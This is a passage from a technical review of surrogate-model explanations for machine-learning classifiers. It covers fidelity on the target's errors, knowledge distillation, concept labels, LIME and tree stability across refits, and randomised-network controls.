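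A target model with 95% accuracy makes only about six errors on 128 test inputs. If a surrogate reproduces five of the six, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of errors it reproduces runs from 36% to almost 100%. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points can take 96 errors, or about 1,900 test inputs. Finding the errors also requires true labels, so an analyst without them can fit a surrogate but can't check whether it reproduces the target's errors.

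When a paper on a two-class task reports both accuracies and the fidelity, a reader can work out how many of the target's errors the surrogate copied. Let a be the target's accuracy, s the surrogate's accuracy, and d the share of inputs on which they disagree. The surrogate alone is right on (d + s − a)/2 of all inputs. Dividing this by the target's error rate, 1 − a, gives the share of errors that the surrogate did not copy. The table applies this to Craven and Shavlik's trees from the 1990s and to three of Ramon and colleagues' trees with grouped features:

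| Task | Overall fidelity | Fidelity where the target is right | Fidelity where the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 95% | 90% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.9% | 97% | 83% |
| Airline tweets (positive or not) | 90.8% | 94% | 63% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 95% | 58% |
| Gender from Facebook likes | 81.7% | 86% | 57% |
| Posts about atheism | 96.1% | 98% | 55% |
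| Promoters | 85.7% | 90% | 40% |

The tree for atheism posts has the highest overall fidelity but reproduces little more than half of its target's errors, while the heart-disease tree reproduces nine in ten. Even that figure needs a control, because an ambiguous case may mislead any classifier, including one trained on true labels. J-Miner's agreement with its target on cases the target got wrong needs the same control.

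### When a surrogate seems to beat its target

A surrogate that is more accurate than its target must disagree with it on some inputs. One of Ramon and colleagues' targets predicted the gender of users of a Czech dating site from the profiles they had rated, with 82.7% accuracy. A tree trained on the target's outputs was 94.4% accurate, but its fidelity was only 77.2%. Perhaps the target's errors were too scattered for a small tree to reproduce, so the tree learned the simpler pattern in the outputs. The tree would be a good replacement for the target, but its low fidelity makes it a poor explanation. Ramon and colleagues conclude that this task didn't need a complex model.

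Another tree for the same target supposedly had 99.6% accuracy and 93.1% fidelity. These figures can't both be right. The target has 82.7% accuracy, so a tree with 99.6% accuracy must disagree with it on at least 16.9% of inputs, which limits the tree's fidelity to 83.1%.

*X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin et al., 2026) reports a surrogate that outperforms the model of hospital records it was built to explain. The target model, CLMBR-T-Base, has 141 million parameters and was trained on the records of 2.57 million patients. At the end of a patient's first day in hospital, it predicts whether they will stay for at least a week and whether they will go to intensive care. The surrogate is a smaller neural network, trained on about 4,000 records for each of the two tasks. Because it is too complicated to read directly, Huang and colleagues used SHAP to find the recorded events that influenced its predictions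 most.

They trained one version on soft labels, which are the target's probabilities (such as 0.62 for a long stay), and another on hard labels, which are the yes-or-no answers that result from cutting those probabilities at 0.5. Both kinds of label come from the target's output rather than the patient's actual outcome.

For long stays, Huang and colleagues report a score of 0.443 for the hard-label surrogate and 0.417 for the target. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the positive cases above the others. But the two models appear to have been scored against different answers:

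| | Really positive | Positive according to the target | Positive in the surrogate's test, as its scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 24.2% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Intensive care | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The last two columns follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The surrogate seems to have been scored against the target's outputs, while the target was scored against real outcomes. If so, 0.443 measures fidelity and 0.417 measures predictive performance, so comparing them doesn't show that the surrogate outperforms the target.

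The surrogate copies the target poorly. It matched the target's long-stay prediction for 76.8% of patients, but always answering "short stay" would have matched 81.6%. For intensive care, the hard-label version found one of the four patients the target had apparently flagged. The soft-label version found none, though it agreed with the target for 99.6% of patients overall.

Huang and colleagues also checked how many of the events behind the surrogate's predictions were known clinical predictors, such as heart rate. They found 31% for predictions of long stays and 27% for predictions of intensive care. This check compares the surrogate with medical knowledge rather than with the target, so a faithful explanation would score low if the target relied on something clinically irrelevant.

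### Why students fail to match their teachers

A small tree may be too simple to match a large network, but there are other obstacles too. Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible, and trained it only on the teacher's outputs.

One teacher was a small network that recognised handwritten digits. It had learned from 200 images and was about 85% accurate. A student trained on 60,000 digit images and up to 697,932 further images of handwriting reached a fidelity of over 99%, meaning that it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. For a larger teacher that sorted photographs into 100 categories, fidelity rose only modestly with extra training images and stayed far below 99%. Fidelity was also low on the IMDB film reviews, one of the datasets in the ProtoSurE experiments.

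In the photograph experiment, the student began with higher accuracy than its teacher, but its accuracy fell as it became a better copy of the teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was more accurate than any student, the student's accuracy rose along with its fidelity to the teacher.

Stanton and colleagues considered two main explanations for why students fail to match their teachers. One was identifiability, since a student could match the teacher on every training input and still differ elsewhere. The other was optimisation, meaning training might fail to find a matching student. They concluded that optimisation was a key reason, because students did not match their teachers even on the training inputs. Optimisation is less of a problem for a linear surrogate, because standard methods can find its best weights. It can still affect small trees, which most algorithms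 build one split at a time without reconsidering earlier splits.

Students trained on the teacher's own training images were more accurate but had lower fidelity than students trained on new images. This is probably because a network classifies most of its training images correctly, so its outputs on them are close to the true labels and reveal few of its errors. An analyst should therefore query the target model on inputs outside its training set, as Hall did with his credit card customers.

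Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, ran the true-label control on a large scale, with over 4,000 networks for images, sound and text. They compared each student with two control networks:

- The first started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned from the true labels, in a different order.
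- The second went through the same distillation procedure as the student, but with the teacher's output replaced by equal probabilities for all classes.

Mason-Williams and colleagues counted knowledge as transferred only if the student was significantly more similar to the teacher than both controls were. They found such transfer in some settings, but it was often marginal. The second control, which was uninformative, often improved accuracy the most, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence that a student has learned anything from its teacher.

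When transfer was substantial, it often raised the student's agreement with the teacher more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety concern, and it is one if the student will replace the teacher. But a surrogate meant to explain the teacher should reproduce its errors too.

The larger gain in agreement on the teacher's errors is also partly due to the greater room for improvement there. For example, if the control already matches the teacher on 95% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, a perfect copy would add 5 points in the first group and 60 in the second. The students also learned partly from true labels, which discouraged them from copying errors, so surrogates trained only on the teacher's outputs might copy more of them.

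The two studies differ on whether it helps to make the teacher's probabilities more equal by raising a setting called the "temperature". Stanton and colleagues got their best fidelity with a raised temperature, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising it reduced transfer. Their students and teachers differed in several ways, so an analyst would have to try training with and without a raised temperature.

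Results for language models also suggest that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring fidelity. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation made students' written reasoning more similar to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity did not correlate with the students' performance to a statistically significant degree.

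### Machine-made concept labels

A concept bottleneck model scores an input for a list of named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. In the original design, people had to annotate the concepts in every training image. Post-hoc versions add a concept layer to an existing network without changing the network itself, and often get their concept labels from other models.

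*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to list the most important features of each class, and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a phrase, to score the images for each feature. "Label-free" means only that nobody annotated the concepts. The last layers still learned from true class labels, so the model explains its own predictions and is not a surrogate for another classifier. It would be a surrogate if those layers learned from another classifier's outputs instead.

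In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that accurate class predictions don't show that the concepts match their names. They replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's activations. With enough of these, accuracy approached that of the original network, and real concept sets of the same size did only slightly better. This happens because a network's activations usually vary in far fewer directions than there are neurons, so a moderate number of random combinations can preserve nearly all the information, which the last layer can use regardless of the concepts' names.

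They then tested machine-made labels on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, where the true concepts were known. The last layer either learned its own rule for turning concepts into classes or had to use the correct rule, such as "red, striped and square means red striped square":

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned rule | Class accuracy, correct rule |
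|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Grounding DINO, an object detector, often missed concepts that were present, but the learned rule hides this problem. The detector's 85% concept accuracy probably comes from the many concepts that are absent from any one image. With the correct rule, its concepts gave the right class 4% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing.

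Human labels can also fail if they come from different images. Concept detectors trained on correctly labelled but visually different pictures were 98% accurate on those pictures and 77% accurate on the shapes. Combined with the correct rule, these detectors predicted the class with 21% accuracy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derived a condition under which wrong concept labels do no harm. Let c be the true label for a concept (1 if it is present, 0 if not), c̃ the machine's label, and fⱼ the activation of neuron j. The concept layer learns the same thing from the machine's labels as from the true ones if

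average of (c̃ − c) × fⱼ = 0 for every neuron j.

The labelling errors must be uncorrelated with everything the network represents. Random errors should then cancel out, while systematic ones distort the concept. The paper's example of a systematic error is a labeller reporting a boat whenever it sees water.

The condition can be tested on 100 imaginary photographs:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
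| Boat | 40 | 10 |
| No boat | 20 | 30 |

A labeller that marks every photograph with water as "boat" gets 30 labels wrong. A concept layer trained on these labels learns to detect water, so it misses all ten boats on land. If instead 30% of the labels in each cell are wrong at random, photographs with boats still have the label "boat" 70% of the time, and the others have it 30% of the time. With enough data, a concept layer that answers "boat" when its predicted probability is above 50% then gives the right yes-or-no answer for every photograph, even though the number of wrong labels is the same.

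But the random errors don't meet the condition. A random error can only turn a boat into "no boat" or the reverse, so the errors correlate with the presence of a boat (−0.55, almost the same as the systematic labeller's −0.56). The two labellers differ in how their errors correlate with water, which is −0.22 for the random errors and +0.53 for the systematic ones.

A yes-or-no answer can be correct even when the condition is violated. Random errors lower the learned probability of a boat from 100% to 70%, which violates the condition, but the answer is still yes because the probability stays above 50%. Schmalwasser and colleagues found no notable correlations between neurons and random errors in their experiments, possibly because each neuron carries only a little information about a concept. A neuron whose correlation with boats was 0.1 would have a correlation of only about −0.05 with the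 random errors.

When examples are scarce, random label errors can create a misleading pattern. With only ten photographs of boats on land, for example, there is a 15% chance that at least half of the labels are wrong.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by the average size of these correlations. On their shapes, Grounding DINO ranks first with the lowest average (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). But with the correct rule, DINOv3's concepts gave by far the best class accuracy and Grounding DINO's the worst. The ranking is therefore a weak guide to which labels to use, and computing it requires the true concept labels.

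### Explainers trained without reference explanations

Some methods train a network to produce explanations directly. SHAP queries the model many times for each input, but a network trained with SHAP's explanations as labels can explain a new input without further queries.

Pan, Moniz and Chawla argue in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* that such a network can be no better than the explanations it imitates. They didn't test this, and the boat example suggests that it is only partly true. SHAP usually samples feature subsets at random, and a network trained on many inputs could average out the resulting noise. But the network would still copy systematic errors, such as those caused by replacing the missing part of an image with grey.

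FastSHAP trains its network on the equation that defines SHAP values and doesn't need finished explanations, although Pan and colleagues include it among the imitators. It does inherit SHAP's way of removing features.

Their own method, FEX, uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. For an image, training works as follows:

1. The explainer gives each part of the image a probability of being kept.
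2. It draws several random selections of parts using these probabilities, and queries the target on each selection with the rest hidden.
3. Each selection gets a reward equal to the target's output for the predicted class divided by the number of parts kept.
4. The explainer makes selections with above-average rewards more likely.

After training, the probabilities are the explanation. FEX thus avoids SHAP's errors, but its reward defines importance in its own way. If the target's output is 0.90 with one part visible and 0.95 with three, the rewards are 0.90 and 0.32, so the reward alone favours the single part. Where either of two parts would be enough, the explanation may treat only one as important.

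Pan and colleagues compared FEX with FastSHAP on an image classifier. They trained FEX on either 50,000 or 1.3 million images, but FastSHAP only on 50,000 because it was too slow for the full set:

| Measure | FEX, 50,000 images | FastSHAP, 50,000 images | FEX, 1.3 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the most important parts disappear (lower is better) | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.322 |
| Accuracy as the least important parts disappear (higher is better) | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.730 |
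| Pixel accuracy against outlines of objects | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.817 |
| Average precision against outlines | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.894 |
| Overlap with outlines | 0.469 | 0.481 | 0.659 |

With the same number of images, FEX is better on two measures and worse on three. It is clearly ahead only when trained on 26 times as many images. Once trained, it explained 1,000 predictions in 7 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for RISE, which queries the target model on random selections for every image. FEX needs no reference explanations, but it is far from a few-example method, since training on 1.3 million images with five selections per image takes at least 6.5 million queries.

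The last three measures use outlines of the object in each picture. Pan and colleagues treat these outlines as the correct explanation, which assumes that the target model relies on the object. If a network recognised ships by the water around them, an explanation that highlighted the water would be faithful but score badly. Huang and colleagues' list of clinical predictors has the same weakness.

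### Whether the target is right

No method that uses only inputs and the target model's outputs can show whether those outputs are correct. Two hospitals could send identical records to the same model and get identical predictions, yet every prediction could be correct at the first hospital and half of them wrong at the second. A label-free method would produce the same surrogate with the same fidelity for both, however many queries it made, because it would receive the same data.

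A surrogate can still make an expert suspicious, as Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree did with a physician. But the suspicion came from the physician's medical knowledge, and the researchers had to look at patients' actual outcomes to investigate it.

Measuring the target's accuracy takes relatively few true labels. If the accuracy is about 95%, we can estimate it to within about 4 points from a random sample of 128 labelled cases. The sample would also contain around six of the target's errors, enough for an initial check of whether the surrogate reproduces them.

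## Repeated runs: whether the explanation survives a new sample

Many different surrogates may reproduce the target's outputs, including its errors, equally well. To test this, researchers keep the target fixed, draw a new sample of inputs, query the target, and refit the surrogate with the same settings. They repeat this perhaps 100 times, then compare the surrogates' outputs and, separately, the explanations a reader would get from them.

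For trees, researchers usually measure how well explanations agree across runs by counting how many runs produced the most common structure. For lists of important features, they often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five features score 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four features, and 2/8, or 0.25, if they share two.

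The target model has to stay the same across runs. If the analyst also retrained it, a change in the explanation might be correct, because the new target might work differently.

### Would the tree split the same way again?

If a new sample changes a tree's first split, everything below it can change too. To address this, *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) tests each split before accepting it. If the test fails, the method queries the target model on more pseudo-samples, made by adding small random changes to real records.

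The method scores splits by the Gini index, which is low when the target gives nearly the same output to everything on one side of the split. Suppose split A beats split B by a gap g on n pseudo-samples. The random error in g is roughly normal with variance σ²/n, where σ measures how much the comparison varies from one input to the next. A second sample has an error of the same size, so the gap in that sample should be roughly normal with mean g and variance 2σ²/n. The estimated chance that B would win next time is

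p = P(Z > g√n / (σ√2)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Bringing this chance down to a tolerated level α takes 2σ²Zα²/g² pseudo-samples, where Zα is the value that Z exceeds with probability α. Halving the gap between two splits therefore quadruples the sample needed. An analyst who already has p from n pseudo-samples can find the new number directly:

n' = n(Zα/Zp)²

If p = 0.3 at n = 1,000, reaching p = 0.05 takes 1,000 × (1.645/0.524)², or about 9,800 pseudo-samples. If the two splits are closer and p = 0.45, it takes about 171,000 pseudo-samples.

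When there are many candidate splits, Zhou and colleagues add up the p-values of all the alternatives, which makes the test cautious. They also cap the number of pseudo-samples, because two equally good splits would otherwise keep the method running indefinitely.

### Fidelity levels off before the structure settles

Zhou and colleagues first tried this on simulated data from a rule that was itself almost a tree, which should have made the task easy. They trained one random forest and fitted a five-layer tree to it 100 times at each of three caps on pseudo-samples per node: 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs at every cap, but all 100 runs produced the same structure only at the highest cap. Fidelity alone would therefore have given no reason to go beyond 10,000.

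They then fitted six-layer trees, with up to 31 splits, to random forests for eight real datasets. For comparison, they used a simpler method that draws one sample, nine times the size of the training data, and builds the whole tree from it. The method with tested splits could use up to 500,000 pseudo-samples per split:

| Data | Pseudo-samples in the single sample | Runs with the commonest tree, single sample | Runs with the commonest tree, tested splits | Different trees in 100 runs, tested splits |
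|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression screening | 4,500 | 1 | 86 | 6 |
| Climate model | 3,600 | 1 | 86 | 4 |
| Breast cancer | 3,150 | 2 | 69 | 6 |
| Cardiotocography (fetal heart rate) | 10,134 | 1 | 68 | 9 |
| White wine | 27,000 | 1 | 30 | 25 |
| Abalone | 28,197 | 4 | 26 | 14 |
| Red wine | 9,900 | 1 | 18 | 26 |
| Cars | 9,000 | 7 | 13 | 41 |

Both kinds of tree matched the forests on roughly 80% or more of inputs, with no clear difference between the two kinds. But the single-sample method almost never produced the same tree twice.

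These counts are strict, because even one changed cut-point makes a tree different. If each of 31 splits had an independent 95% chance of reappearing, the whole tree would reappear in only about 20% of runs. Having few features also doesn't guarantee stability, since the car data have only six and their trees varied the most.

The formula helps explain why fidelity stabilizes before the explanation does. Suppose the target has two classes, one tree matches it on 90% of inputs and another on 89.5%, and the two trees differ on 6% of inputs. Choosing between them by fidelity at α = 0.05 would take about 13,000 examples. With 128 examples, the comparison would pick the better tree only about 59% of the time. Picking the wrong tree lowers fidelity by just half a percentage point but may give the analyst a quite different explanation.

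One of the trees in the paper explains a forest that predicts reoffending. Thirteen of the tree's 15 splits are on age or the number of previous offences, but one, which applies to 918 of the 7,214 defendants, is on whether the defendant is African-American. Anyone checking the forest for racial bias would want to know how often that split reappears when the tree is rebuilt from a new sample, but Zhou and colleagues don't give that count for this tree.

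### Comparing whole surrogates

Hooker later worked on a more general version of the test with two other researchers. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare finished surrogates instead of single splits, so the test also works for models that aren't trees:

1. Fit many candidate surrogates, such as 100 trees fitted to 100 different samples.
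2. Group the candidates that have the same structure. Trees belong together if they use the same features in the same places, even if the cut-points differ.
3. Take the best candidate from each group and estimate the chance that a new sample would favour another group.
4. If the chances add up to more than 5%, enlarge the sample and start again, up to 100,000 pseudo-samples.

They ran this 100 times on random forests for two medical datasets and compared the results with surrogates fitted to 1,000 pseudo-samples. The table gives the share of runs that produced the commonest structure:

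| Surrogate | Mammograms, 1,000 pseudo-samples | Mammograms, with the test | Breast cell samples, 1,000 pseudo-samples | Breast cell samples, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, three levels | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| List of if-then rules | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

Some of the variation at 1,000 pseudo-samples was minor. The two most common mammogram trees differed only in which age group the last split used. But at least 27% of the trees split first on whether the mass had a well-defined margin, while at least 64% split first on whether its shape was irregular.

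The most common structure in small samples is not always the most common in larger ones. The most common rule list at 1,000 pseudo-samples appeared in 21% of runs, but in only 1% of runs with the test. The third most common list rose from 19% to 94%. Refitting a surrogate many times on small samples and keeping the most frequent result can therefore give the wrong answer.

The method did not make seven-level trees more stable on the breast cell data, because so many different trees fitted about equally well that telling them apart would have taken an infeasible number of queries. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues generated each feature independently, which made three-level trees more stable. They point out that this may separate the candidate trees using combinations of features that rarely occur in practice.

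### The feature and the cut-point

Across repeated runs, a tree may consistently split on age first but use different cut-points. In *Distillation Decision Tree*, Lu and Lee (2022) measure these two kinds of stability separately. At each node, their method fits a one-split tree to a fresh sample, usually 100 times. First-level stability describes how often each feature is selected, and second-level stability describes how much the cut-point varies for a given feature. The final tree uses the most frequent split at each node.

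For a feature that ranges from a to b and has one best cut-point, Lu and Lee give an approximate 95% interval of 3(b − a)/(2n) on either side of the fitted value. With ages from 20 to 80 and 128 examples, that is about eight months either way. This looks too narrow, because the derivation treats the fitted cut-point as if it were the sampled value closest to the best cut-point, although they report a simulation that supports the interval.

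If several splits are equally good, the chosen split keeps changing from one sample to the next, however large the samples are. Lu and Lee call this split oscillation. It is a case where the target's outputs do not determine a single tree.

One test used a random forest that had learned a complicated function from 50 points. Of the nine splits in the surrogate tree, eight used the same feature in every refit and the ninth did so in 97%. The function had only two features, though, so each split had only one alternative.

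### How many altered inputs LIME needs

LIME alters inputs at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one breast cancer prediction, with 1,000 altered inputs per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently.

S-LIME adds a test like the one for tree splits. LIME often selects features one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates best with what the surrogate doesn't yet explain. S-LIME estimates the chance that a new sample would rank the runner-up first. If that chance is too high, it calculates n' with the same formula and starts again with more altered inputs.

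The table gives the average Jaccard index between 20 repeated runs, for 50 cases from each dataset:

| Target | Top feature, LIME | Top feature, S-LIME | Top five, LIME | Top five, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest for breast cancer, 30 features | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Neural network for sepsis, 600 features | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME used 1,000 altered inputs throughout, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. A score of 0.34 means that two LIME explanations for the same patient typically shared only two or three of their five features, so a doctor who ran LIME twice could get two rather different lists of measurements. S-LIME almost eliminates this variation, but one explanation may take 100,000 queries. Zhou and colleagues caution that a linear surrogate with a few features might not suit this neural network, in which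 case even a stable list would describe it poorly.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, take a different approach and report how uncertain each weight is. Their method, BayesLIME, gives every weight a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the weight with 95% probability according to the method's statistical model. After a first batch of S altered inputs, it estimates how many more are needed:

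G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²) − S

Here s² is the linear surrogate's weighted average squared error on the first batch, and π̄ is the average weight LIME gives those inputs based on their closeness to the original. W is the desired half-width of the interval. With S = 200, s² = 0.02, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.02, the formula gives about 1,340 more inputs. Halving W to 0.01 raises this to about 5,950.

For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated number of queries needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones, so no single number would suit every input. The intervals were fairly reliable. With only 100 altered inputs, they contained the weights from a run with 10,000 between 91% and 97% of the time, depending on the data.

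Overlapping intervals show an analyst who can run only a hundred queries which features the data can't yet rank. In one example about reoffending, the intervals overlapped after 100 queries, but after 2,000 the defendant's sex clearly had the largest weight. However, the intervals cover only sampling error. Their width shrinks towards zero with more queries even where a linear surrogate fits badly, an error that BayesLIME estimates separately.

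Mathematical guarantees are much less useful for planning. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) and *GLIME* (2023) both prove that LIME's weights settle as the number of altered inputs grows. For a picture divided into d regions, the number that guarantees this grows with d⁷ in the 2021 paper and with d⁵ × 2⁴ᵈ in the 2023 paper. With 20 regions, d⁷ alone is 1.28 billion, whereas Slack and colleagues, who used 20 regions per picture, never estimated that they needed more than 20,000 altered inputs. Both guarantees also contain the factor e^(4/σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, so reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number by about 160,000.

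### What a high stability score can hide

Checking for instability takes less work than fixing it. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that its stability measure for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although five runs made the features in one dataset look somewhat easier to tell apart than they were.

A method can get a perfect score on repeated runs just because of how it works. *ITL-LIME* (2025) describes a version of LIME that uses real records instead of random alterations. Its repeated explanations had a Jaccard index of 1 on every dataset, while on one of them ordinary LIME scored 0.79 and S-LIME 0.97. But a method that uses the same records each time is likely to produce the same explanation. The test doesn't show whether another hospital's records would lead to the same explanation.

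More realistic inputs can reduce stability. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares LIME with two variants that fill in the hidden parts of a photograph. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, LIME scored 0.889 for agreement on the ranking of the top ten regions, and the variants scored 0.852 and 0.723, where 1 is perfect agreement. This result alone is not a reason to prefer ordinary LIME, since its explanations may be consistent but based on unnatural pictures.

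Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured stability, fidelity and the effect on the target together. They used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types, and changed only how LIME divided the page into regions. Quickshift and SLIC, two standard methods, group pixels by colour and position. The alternatives used blocks of text, a grid, or both:

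| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fidelity (R²) | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Blocks of text | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Blocks of text, plus the background as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 |
| Blocks of text, plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between the region weights from different runs. The insertion score is high if the network's confidence recovers quickly as the most important regions reappear on a blank page.

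The three measures rank the methods differently. SLIC is far more stable than Quickshift but fits the network less well. Adding the background as a region gives the best fit but one of the worst insertion scores. The plain grid is the most stable, probably in part because it has only 16 regions. With hundreds of regions, most weights are close to zero and their order is largely noise, which lowers the rank correlation even if the top few regions never change.

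Many of these documents contain identification codes that reveal the document type, and earlier research had found that networks rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and LIME with blocks of text ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC's fairly stable explanations therefore usually missed a shortcut that someone auditing the network would want to find.

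*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) improves fidelity by replacing LIME's straight lines with lines that can bend at chosen points, and by sampling closer to the input. Together these changes reduced the average error by 65% compared with LIME on five datasets. The added flexibility could make stability harder to achieve, though, because a new sample can also change where the lines bend.

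### Refitting a prototype surrogate

Wei and colleagues didn't report whether another 128 inputs would give ProtoSurE the same prototypes. Their 2,000 answered inputs for each model and dataset are enough for 15 separate samples of 128. Fitting a surrogate to each sample, with the same encoder and number of prototypes, would test this directly.

Readers see each prototype as a training sentence, so two surrogates trained on entirely different texts would normally show different sentences even if their prototypes were nearly identical. Instead of comparing sentences, a researcher could pair the closest prototypes from two runs and compare their positions and weights. It would also help to compare the prototypes' combined vector for each class. If that stayed the same while the prototypes changed, readers would be getting different explanations of the same classifier.

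### When several different surrogates will do

Instability doesn't matter if the surrogate will replace the target, because several surrogates with equal fidelity can each be useful. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou and colleagues accept that a tree can then explain its own decisions even if chance partly determined its structure. Their depression data came from 836 patients who had answered 88 questions. The most common tree requires at most five of these answers and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. If another tree did equally well with five different questions, a clinic could use either.

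Different surrogates can also help an analyst find different possible flaws in the target. The analyst can then check each one by querying the target, as Bastani and colleagues did with their diabetes forest.

Lu and Lee fitted trees to different models of Boston house prices and described all of the explanations as valid. The tree for a random forest emphasised air pollution, while the tree for another model emphasised crime. They suggest that an estate agent could choose whichever explanation matches a client's concerns. The trees explain different models, so both could be right. But if one of those models had set the price, a client who asked why would need the explanation for that model, whatever their concerns.

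The reply also fails when a refused applicant wants to know the reason, when a regulator asks whether a model uses postcode, or when a bank compares explanations before and after an update. In the last case, the tree might change by chance even if the update changed nothing. Instability also lets a company choose which explanation to publish. If 20% of refits produced a tree that didn't mention postcode, a lender that refitted its surrogate ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one such tree, and could publish it with an honest fidelity score.

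## Tests on systems where the right explanation is known

A stable explanation can still be wrong about the target, so researchers test explainers on targets whose workings they already know. They can plant a rule in the target and check whether the explainer finds it, or use a target that has learned nothing and check whether the explainer still reports something.

The second kind of test has a precedent in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

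### An untrained network that seems to know about sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. When they correlated the main patterns of activation in each layer with the sentences' sentiment labels, several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activations, and it did better than chance on sentences outside its training set.

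The correlations appear because so many were tested. Even if nothing were related to sentiment, about 10 of every 200 would be significant at p < 0.05. The researchers expect a standard correction to remove them.

The probe is harder to dismiss because the activations do contain the information it uses. A network with random weights still produces different activations for a sentence with "awful" in it than for one with "wonderful", and a classifier can learn the difference. The classifier's success does not show that the network itself computes sentiment.

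### Explanations as answers to queries

The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate and defines the task by three choices:

- The query distribution μ says which questions about the target the surrogate should answer, and how much each one counts.
- The admissible surrogates E are the permitted forms of explanation, such as all trees three levels deep.
- The discrepancy measure D says how far a surrogate's answer is from the truth.

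The error of a surrogate e is then

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q), with q drawn from μ,

and the best explanation is the surrogate in E with the lowest error. The task is identifiable if only one surrogate has that lowest error, apart from differences that the analyst has agreed to ignore.

L(e) is 1 minus the fidelity when the queries are about the target's output on ordinary inputs and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Queries can also be about what the target would output if someone changed one feature, or one activation inside the network, and left the rest alone, and a surrogate with perfect fidelity can get these wrong.

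### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure. The examples here show what happens to each as the analyst collects more inputs of the same kind:

| Failure | Example | With more inputs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | LIME lists different features for the same sepsis patient on each run | The list settles down |
| Misspecification: no admissible surrogate fits well | A linear surrogate for a target that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present | Both weights settle at zero, although both features matter |
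| Non-identifiability: several surrogates fit equally well | Every applicant from a refused postcode also has a low income | Trees that split on either feature still fit perfectly |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe predicts sentiment from random BERT, and someone concludes that BERT computes it | The probe's accuracy becomes more precise, and the conclusion is still wrong |

More data reduces only estimation error, and it doesn't remove all of that. Without a correction for multiple tests, about one in twenty irrelevant correlations will be significant at the 5% level, whatever the sample size. These false correlations do get smaller with more data, because a correlation must reach about 0.11 to be significant with 300 sentences but only about 0.01 with 30,000.

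An explanation might therefore be unstable because a hundred examples are too few, but in the other three cases even a million examples would not make it correct. Misspecification shows up as low fidelity, but the other two problems can occur even when fidelity is perfect.

### Comparing the result with randomised networks

The proposed remedy for dead salmons is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network:

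1. Measure how well the explanation fits the trained network.
2. Randomise the network's weights B times, repeating the whole analysis each time.
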